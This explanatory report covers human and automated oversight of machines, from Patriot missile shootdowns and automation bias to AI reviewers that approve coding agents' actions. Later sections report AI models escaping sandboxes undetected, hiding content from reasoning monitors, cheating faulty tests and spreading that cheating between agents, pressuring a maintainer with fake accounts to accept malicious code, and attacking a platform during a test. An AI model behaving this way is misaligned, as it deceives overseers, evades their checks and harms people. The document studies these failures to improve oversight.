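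### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it needs an operator's consent to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes the shot. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew.

According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the Patriot system misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew engaged it in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a second look before any further shot, so they had units keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had studied the Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's work on operator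 vigilance after the shootdowns.

Some time later, radar interference made the system show a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the officer's units were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, detected the F-18 and destroyed it. Because of the commanders' extra safeguard, an order to ready the launchers was in effect an order to fire, and the officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.

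A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot missile system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot units engaged enemy ballistic missiles only nine times, while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

With these numbers, even a very accurate system's alarms would often be false. Suppose the Patriot mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one flight in 10,000. That would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. An operator who had seen the system perform well in training would have little reason to expect this.

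The task force recommended more operator involvement and control. It also blamed the poor equipment used to identify friendly aircraft and the weak links between air-defence systems. These problems could leave a battery with little outside information to check against its own screen, and operators who can see only what the software shows can't do much to correct it.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who hadn't stopped the second missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army taught them. In 1992 he had written a paper warning about heavy reliance on automatic mode, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether the Army should have known better. But the task force's criticism of the training supports his view.

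Hawley even doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system. He quotes a general's description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He thinks an automatic system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, because the crew can't tell when to intervene. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get specific authorisation before firing. This restored a consent rule, but ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for crews to ask, so the rule effectively removed the Patriot from combat.

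### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it enough. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, as when a developer approves a harmful command. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a user may assume an agent is working properly because no prompt has appeared.

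*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on this bias and on complacency, the related habit of monitoring a machine too little. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do when someone supervises an agent while writing their own code. A Patriot crew on a quiet shift may instead have too little to do, and watching for a rare event for a long time is tiring even without distractions.

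Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and training or instructions don't prevent automation bias, which can affect teams as well as individuals. A reminder to read each prompt carefully is therefore unlikely to do much. Hawley still favours training, but he wants crews to face hard cases in which the system is wrong, so that they learn when to doubt it. He says Army training before 2003 relied too much on rote drills.

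The wrong answer in Austin doesn't fit this pattern. The car had stopped because its software flagged a possible active school bus, and the assistant overruled it. A person who trusted the machine too much would have accepted the flag. Making reviewers more sceptical of machines could therefore make this kind of mistake more common.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring or education. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a way that enables overseers to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state. The law names automation bias and requires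 that overseers can "remain aware" of it.

If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions don't prevent the bias, making people aware of it is a weak remedy. A provider could put a warning in the manual and still design an approval screen that people accept without reading. The article's opening requirement is more useful because it requires effective human oversight while the system is in use. A regulator could check this by asking how many planted errors the overseers catch.

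When a system identifies people remotely, such as by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, border, migration and asylum authorities may be exempt where the law considers this disproportionate. If each person independently catches 13.6% of errors, together they catch only about 25%. They will catch fewer if the same misleading picture fools both, or if each relies on the other to look properly.

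The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in an annex to the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Act excludes military systems, and a coding agent doing ordinary programming would not normally count as high-risk.

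### What makes a review effective

How carefully people can read approval requests depends largely on how many they get. A user who gets 200 requests a day and spends 30 seconds on each will spend 100 minutes on them. A busy person will choose to spend two seconds on each, which takes less than seven minutes in total. Designers can avoid many of these requests by having the agent work on a separate copy of the files, where it can do no lasting damage, and requiring approval only when its work would affect something outside that copy.

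When Yan's participants saw fewer prompts, they let more excessive actions through, so asking less often isn't enough. The remaining questions also have to be ones a person can judge. A plan is often easier to judge than a command, because the user knows what they want done even if they can't read the code that does it.

A plan can sound reasonable and leave out the harmful step. A plan to "clean up old branches", for example, might not mention deleting them from the shared server. Approval should therefore cover only the actions the plan describes, and the agent should ask again before doing anything else that would be hard to undo.

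Reviewers need to see what an action will do, not just the command that does it. For example, an approval prompt could show that the agent is about to delete 340 files, 12 of which have no backup. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether the user could recover from an action. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, over half of the responses called for agents that work within limits, show what they are doing or can undo it.

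People have enough time to think only if the machine can wait safely. The Waymo car in Austin was stationary and empty, so a second assistant could have checked the first one's answer. A Patriot crew facing a real ballistic missile does not have time for such a check, so people make the useful decisions earlier, when they choose the operating mode and the areas where friendly aircraft can fly safely.

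Anthropic found that people miss most dangerous commands, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to important live systems themselves. This advice is sound if it means looking carefully once at a change the user knows is important, but a review would do little good if the user had already answered some two hundred prompts that day.

Organisations can use fake errors to measure how many real ones their reviewers are likely to catch in normal work. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to test whether screeners notice them. A company could similarly mix harmless fakes that look like dangerous commands into its agents' approval prompts, and tell reviewers immediately after each miss. The tests would also give reviewers a reason to expect that the next prompt might be one they should refuse.

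## Automated reviewers between the agent and the human

Because users approve almost every command an agent proposes, AI companies have begun to hand routine approvals to a second AI model. Anthropic introduced this feature, called auto mode, in Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI added a similar one to its coding agent, Codex, the next month. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

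### Which actions the reviewer checks

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it explained that the feature sorts actions into three tiers. The lowest tier runs without review and covers tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and actions the user's own rules already allow. But auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow almost any code, such as one that permits every Python program. Otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would run without review.

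The middle tier covers edits to files inside the project folder. These edits also run without review, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists exceptions, including Claude Code's own configuration files.

Everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. In one case Anthropic describes, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the reviewer blocked the agent when it tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account.

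### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer checks each action against more than twenty rules, which cover risks such as irreversible deletion, weakened security and sending private data outside the company. It then looks for an applicable exception and for evidence that the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose to do by itself counts as unauthorised. If a user writes "can we fix this?", the reviewer should treat it as a question, not as permission to start.

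The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic left out the explanations because an agent could argue persuasively for a bad action, and the results because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions (prompt injection). When Anthropic included both, the reviewer did worse on overreaching actions. When the reviewer saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

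If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job 123, a reviewer that doesn't see the results can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few selected facts. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the software checks whether there is any and tells the reviewer.

When one agent delegates a task to another, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the second agent's work would always look authorised to the reviewer. The reviewer therefore also checks the task before the second agent starts, while the user's original request is still visible.

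### Two stages and their error rates

The reviewer first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the same model examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and may allow the action.

Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
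|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage can only clear actions, so it was bound to reduce false blocks and increase misses. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it represents about nine misses out of 52, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

How often a block is correct also depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. With both stages, the reviewer blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions, catches about 8 of the dangerous ones and lets 2 through, so about one block in six is correct. That share would rise to about two in three if 100 of the actions were dangerous, and fall to about one in 49 if only one were.

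With the first stage alone, the reviewer would block about 850 harmless actions and catch about 9 dangerous ones. Adding the second stage avoids about 810 of those false blocks but lets through about one more dangerous action. If each false block wastes ten seconds, the second stage saves a little over two hours. That is worthwhile if the extra dangerous action deletes a test file, but not if it publishes a company's passwords. Anthropic now has a separate category for actions the reviewer should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to outsiders.

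A stricter reviewer may also provide no protection if users switch it off. OpenAI made this argument in December 2025 about a model that checks code for mistakes, and chose to have it find somewhat fewer mistakes in return for fewer false alarms.

The number of blocks is weak evidence that a reviewer is working well. Gusto, a software company, found that about 10% of its sessions contained a block, which Anthropic presented as evidence that auto mode was "doing real work". But if a reviewer blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of containing at least one block.

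### When the human takes over again

A false block usually does little harm, because the agent can look for another route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

If false blocks occurred at random on 0.4% of harmless actions, the chance that any given three in a row would all be blocked would be about one in 16 million, and 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate. So when a session reaches either limit, the cause is probably systematic. The agent may keep attempting something it shouldn't, or the reviewer may lack a fact about the company's systems and keep blocking legitimate work. Anthropic considers missing information the usual explanation.

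Unattended sessions originally ended when they reached these limits, but according to Anthropic's later documentation, the agent keeps working without the refused action. If the reviewer returns no decision, the software refuses the action.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

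These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common harm was overall. For example, the safety systems might have flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 flagged manual sessions and 72 flagged auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. Counting only harm in flagged sessions, auto mode had a lower overall rate only if its sessions were less than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones. Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates. If auto mode sessions were flagged less often than manual ones, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than the figures suggest.

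Users also choose when to use auto mode. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, quotes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will involve riskier work, making auto mode look safer than it is.

The rating model may have favoured auto mode too. It had to judge whether the user had asked for the action, which is also the judgement the reviewer most often gets wrong. If both models mistook a vague request for permission, the resulting harm would not count as unrequested.

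A trial that randomly assigned users to each mode would avoid most of these problems. Auto mode is plausibly safer than approving prompts by habit, given the existing evidence and the study in which paid testers missed most dangerous commands. But this evidence doesn't establish that auto mode is safer than careful review, and Anthropic conceded in March that it is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

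### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can normally edit files in chosen folders and run commands but can't use the network. It has to request permission for any action outside these limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that can answer these requests in place of the user.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
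|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Only actions that need permission to cross a boundary |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
| Refusals before the agent must stop | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

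*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720, but auto-review approved 713 of them and refused 7. After four refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user.

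In tests on invented cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overreaching actions. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 83%, which comes from real cases. Trębacz and colleagues also say that testers misled the system into approving some commands, and that it can't be relied on to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model might do harm inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check.

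A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one attempt at that exact action. The reviewer then checks the action again and may still refuse it if company policy doesn't let users make that decision.

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models even without auto mode, so the reviewer can have contributed very little to that result. Auto-review could make a larger difference, since 19% of attacks succeeded when the OpenAI model ran without restrictions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant permission prompts, but wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection.

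### Checking what an action does

Controllers simulate a plan before sending it to a Mars rover. Auto mode's reviewer usually has to predict an action's effects from the command instead, and the prediction may be wrong if the command starts a program whose contents the reviewer hasn't seen.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a reviewer called Caper that works more like the rover team. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

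In one test, a user asked an agent to update a database with a command that also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

Harm occurred in 6.7% of 682 programming tasks with Caper and 14.8% with auto mode. In 102 tasks where a harmless-looking tool did hidden damage, the rates were 7.8% and 62.7%. The experiment used an OpenAI model as the reviewer in both systems, so these aren't error rates for auto mode as Anthropic ships it. But when Wu, Chen and colleagues kept Claude Code and both models the same and replaced only the approval step with Caper, harm in the 102 tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, so seeing the effects evidently helped.

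The report of effects also reduced false blocks. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless version with the same request and command. Caper's model blocked 62% of the harmless versions without the report and 1% with it. Better information can reduce both false blocks and missed dangers, whereas a reviewer that lacks it can usually reduce one only by increasing the other.

Running the command first took about half a second. Caper has to keep the network off during this trial run because a snapshot can't undo effects outside the workspace.

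Letting a driverless car reject human advice is useful for the same reason, but only when the car can resolve the question using its own sensors.

### Shared blind spots

A reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the agent adds little protection. Suppose each misjudges 10 of 1,000 situations. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same situation only once in 10,000. If they misjudge the same 10, the reviewer catches none of the agent's mistakes.

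AI models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this tendency was stronger among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as models improved.

Using another company's model as the reviewer may help less than hoped. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Forecasting differs from reviewing commands, but the result is a reason to test a pair of models together before relying on one to check the other.

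A model can often catch a mistake in someone else's work that it would miss in its own, a pattern that *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found in most of the models it tested. A separate reviewer may therefore help even if it is the same model as the agent. The agent also has to finish its task, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should go ahead.

Anthropic's 17% miss rate already reflects some shared mistakes, because the test used real actions that an agent had attempted. But the test included an action only if an employee refused it or someone flagged it later. Problems that the agent, the reviewer and the people all overlooked are missing from the 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be higher. A reviewer that sees different evidence, as Caper's does, probably does more to reduce shared mistakes than one that merely comes from a different company.

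### Unclear consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might write "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the shared history of the code, which the user never mentioned. Anthropic reworded the reviewer's instructions to try to fix this, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

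*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 requests, many of them vague about what the agent could delete, cancel or restart. Of 142 unsafe actions, 115 (81%) went through. Some were edits inside the project, which the reviewer doesn't check. The reviewer allowed 70% of the unsafe actions it did check and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the requests to be hard. Their results suggest that the reviewer is least reliable when the user is unclear, which is also when the agent is most likely to guess wrong.

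A clear request can prevent much of the overreach. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Claude Code overreached in 17.1% of runs when the request didn't state what it was allowed to do, and never when it did. But *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list what is off limits.

Users can also set limits during a conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the reviewer should block any attempt to send code to a server until the user lifts the restriction. But the reviewer reads the restriction from the conversation each time, so it can lose the restriction when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule that forbids the action.

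The agent could also ask what the user meant, and a short question before a deletion would often be better than a guess by the agent or the reviewer. But auto mode encourages the agent to ask fewer clarifying questions so that it can work for longer, which leaves more of these doubts for the reviewer to settle.

### People who get less practice

If a model handles the routine approvals, people may be less able to judge the difficult ones. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), which looked at a related concern. According to published notes on that study, checking an agent's work takes technical skills that may fade if people rely on the agent too much.

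Hawley raised the same worry about Patriot crews, who had to intervene in an automatic system they didn't fully understand. Vorwerck reports that in auto mode Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, so a user who gets a prompt may have forgotten what the agent was doing. And if five in six of the reviewer's blocks are false, users may learn to overrule it without looking closely.

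On the other hand, users who approved 97% of prompts were hardly practising careful review before. Some engineers now save their attention for the work that matters most. An engineer at the robotics company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but reads every comment the agent drafts on a colleague's code before it goes out. Garner Health's platform engineering manager stops auto mode from approving messages to other people.

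Companies could also give people deliberate practice by having them check actions that the reviewer's first stage blocked and its second stage then cleared. In the example of 10,000 actions, there are about 810 of these, and roughly one is dangerous. Among the 9,100 or so actions that passed the first stage, the rate is about one in 14,000. An hour of checking the cleared actions would therefore turn up far more of the reviewer's mistakes than an hour of checking a random sample, which would contain almost nothing of interest. It would also give people practice on cases on which the two stages had disagreed.

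## Where the comparison with more capable AI holds and where it fails

When a Mars rover sends home a picture of the ground, its software hasn't chosen the picture to persuade anyone to approve a longer drive. Supervisors of rovers, cars and weapons rely on facts like this, usually without having to think about them. Such facts may not hold for more capable AI agents, which can do long and varied work at or above the level of a skilled person. Five assumptions matter most:

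| Assumption | Mars rovers | Driverless cars | Military systems | Advanced AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine doesn't act to influence its supervisor | Holds | Holds | Holds, though an enemy may deceive both | Has failed in tests |
| The supervisor can judge the answer | Holds, given hours of work | Usually holds | Depends on the target and the link | Often fails for large pieces of work |
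| Failures are mostly independent | Holds, with one rover per team | Fails in a blackout or when cars share a software fault | Often fails, since an enemy can exploit one weakness repeatedly | Can fail badly when agents read each other's work |
| The machine stays inside its boundary | Holds | Usually holds | Usually holds | Has failed in serious incidents |
| The domain is bounded and mistakes are visible | Holds | Mostly holds | Often fails for mistaken targets | Often fails |

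### Influence on the supervisor

Rover planners and remote assistants sometimes work from bad information because a camera is dirty or a position estimate is wrong. Military operators also face deliberate deception, but it comes from an enemy who sets out decoys or sends false orders, not from the machine, which gains nothing by misleading anyone.

AI agents are different because their training rewards work that people or automated graders rate highly, which can include work that only looks good. The supervisor also learns what an agent is doing largely from text the agent writes.

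The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical monitoring arrangement, in which one AI model reviews another's actions and the reasoning the other model writes down while planning them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

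One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests managed only problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that relies on written reasoning has little to examine when a model solves problems this way.

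AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. These tests measured how well models can omit content when told to, and AISI gave no figures for how often models omit it in ordinary use.

A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. JPL can learn a lot from simulating a drive because the rover's software doesn't react to being in a simulator. Safety tests of AI models rely on the same assumption, which is becoming less reliable. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the figures Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its safety audits using tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of them, the model appeared to treat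 the situation as a test and to let this affect a real choice. For three earlier models, the figures were between 32% and 36%.

As cheema objects, Anthropic said little about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If it behaved better, the audits make it look safer than it is. But a model that thinks nothing around it is real may behave worse.

According to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during an AISI cybersecurity test, apparently in July 2026, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, was in much the same position as a user at an approval gate. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

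Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence against a model even when it reasons that the scene is simulated. That seems right, because an agent doing real work could also mistake its situation for a simulation.

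None of this shows that ordinary agents often manipulate their users. But a supervisor who relies on an agent's account of its work needs some evidence the agent didn't write, such as a list of the files it changed.

### Answers that are hard to judge

Anyone with a clear view can tell within seconds whether a school bus has its stop arm out. The Waymo assistant in Austin got this wrong, but investigators could determine the right answer from the facts of the scene. Rover planners have a harder job, but they have hours and a simulator to work with, and each plan covers only a day or a weekend.

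A large code change is much harder to judge. Suppose an agent rewrites 10,000 lines of a program overnight, and a careful engineer can review 300 lines an hour. The review takes about 33 hours, most of a working week. If the agent makes a change that size every weeknight, the engineer can check only about one in five.

Some answers are easy to check even though they are long or hard to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is correct. A mathematical proof can also be easy to check if its author writes it in a formal language, because a small program can then check every step, however long the proof is. A person still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted, because a flawless proof of a badly worded statement may be useless.

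Most code changes have no such check. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and nobody has written down everything a company wants its billing system to do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies scarce expertise and slow feedback as two things that make checking more expensive. A remote assistant who suggests a path around some cones finds out almost immediately whether it worked, while a manager who approves an agent's new rules for granting loans may wait years to see who repays.

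The assumption therefore holds for only some advanced AI work, though designers can partly influence where it holds. They can ask for ten small changes instead of one large one, or require a formal proof where the subject allows it. Much valuable work, such as a business strategy or a new research plan, won't suit either method.

### Failures that spread

During the San Francisco blackout, hundreds of Waymo cars needed help at the same time because they met the same problem. The cars didn't learn from one another to stop at dark traffic lights, but AI agents that read each other's work can also copy each other's mistakes.

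*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions told agents not to write code that singled out particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it wrote code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

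Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each member had submitted. Software labelled any code that passed the visible tests, including cheats, as "accepted". Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A supervisor of 16 agents who relied on the rate for lone agents would expect about one cheat. At 94%, there would be 15.

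Rejecting the cheats didn't fully stop them from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one cheat out of 172, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission, and that a rejection removes this permission but still lets them see how to cheat from the code. Deleting rejected cheats from the record would be a sensible precaution, though Vaid didn't test whether it would stop the spread.

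Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

The results don't apply equally to every model or task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a good record in one setting may not carry over to another. Vaid also used only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

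Cheating could also carry over to a new task. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty shared record. Of the agents whose first record had shown an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, and no agent in the networks cheated on the second problem.

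A company could therefore start new agents for new tasks instead of letting a conversation or a team's record grow for weeks. It should also not treat agreement among agents as independent confirmation, since ten agents that read the same record may provide little more evidence than one.

The older cases only partly meet this assumption. Each rover has its own team and terrain, so one rover's mistakes do not spread to the others. But cars with the same software drove into the same closed lanes, and military aircraft that share sensor data could also share a false sighting.

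### Leaving the permitted area

The limits on rovers and cars are partly physical. Perseverance can't leave Mars, and a car with a flat battery can't drive. When a machine does go beyond its permitted limits, as a Fire Scout helicopter did when it entered restricted airspace near Washington, the usual cause is a fault.

The limits on an agent are mostly software, such as passwords, permissions and network rules. An agent that is good at programming may be good at finding gaps in these limits, and may look for gaps if it can't finish its task any other way.

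In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found an unauthorised way to communicate with each other and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that roughly 700 agents joined the attack, which seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored.

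AISI has measured the problem by telling models to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs.

AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off, so these aren't the released product's failure rates. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. A stronger sandbox forces an agent into the kind of behaviour that monitors detect best, which is a good reason to combine strong sandboxes with monitoring.

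The other protections depend on this one. Limits like those a commander gives a drone offer little protection if the machine can change them. A halt order stops a model's output, but not a program the agent has left running on someone else's computer.

### Mistakes nobody sees

Perseverance works in and around one crater, and Waymo's cars drive on roads in a few cities. Engineers can list most of what could go wrong there, and failures such as a stuck wheel or a dented car are easy to notice. But a military system's failure can go unnoticed, since a commander may never learn that a weapon hit the wrong truck.

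The same AI agent may write software and negotiate with a supplier, so nobody can list all its possible mistakes in advance. Many of these mistakes leave no visible damage. For example, a program with a security hole works normally until someone exploits it.

AISI had to build a monitor and revise it several times to find out how often models cheated in its own tests. AISI describes the resulting counts as lower bounds. The true number is hard to estimate because people can check the monitor only against kinds of cheating they know how to recognise. Suppose the monitor finds 40 cases and catches 80% of the examples that people had already identified by hand. Those figures imply 50 cases in total, excluding any kind of cheating that nobody has recognised.

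Much of the progress in the older cases came from mistakes that people could see. Perseverance's planners raised the slip limit after the rover stopped on a sand ripple, and Waymo changed its software after its cars entered construction zones. An organisation whose agents make hidden mistakes has fewer chances to learn this way. It can look for those mistakes by examining a random sample of finished work in depth, including work that passed every check.

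### The saving from fewer supervisors

Supervision makes up a larger share of the total cost as the machine's own work gets cheaper. Suppose an agent's work on a task costs $10 and an expert's check costs $20. A company that skips the check saves two-thirds of the total. If the agent's cost falls to $1, skipping the check saves 95%.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* models this divergence. Computing power and accumulated knowledge make tasks cheaper to automate, while expert checking gets more expensive. In the model, companies deploy agents unchecked rather than waiting until people can check them, and hidden risks build up.

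Some evidence of this pressure comes from Anthropic, which reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more sets of code changes for review, and that Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews the results in the morning. If 25% more changes reach the same reviewers, each change gets a fifth less of their time. The figure may overstate auto mode's effect, because the people who chose it may already have been more productive. Robotaxi companies face the same pressure. Pony AI, for example, plans to have one assistant for every 30 cars.

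However, visible failures give a car company a reason to pay for supervision, because it can lose permission to operate. Cruise lost its driverless permits, and Waymo lost access to California's freeways. A software company that skips its reviews may save money this month and not see the damage until years later, and it may never connect the two.

People who accept most of this still disagree about what to do. Some want AI to do more of the supervising, some want governments to require human control, and others want to build systems with less autonomy.

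### Delegating more review to AI

In Anthropic's study, the automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did, and it did as well late in a session as at the start. This is an argument for delegating routine approvals to it, so that people can concentrate on large decisions, such as whether to adopt a plan.

Developers can also test and improve an automated reviewer in ways they can't with a tired person. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, devised artificial attacks on auto mode's reviewer, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also describes a real session in which the reviewer stopped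 an agent from shutting down programs on a large scale, which would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as a large decision. An agent that makes 40 small changes to a shop's pricing software over a month may have set the shop's pricing policy, although no single change seemed worth a manager's time. Someone has to review the combined effect of the changes regularly, even if the agent doesn't ask for a review.

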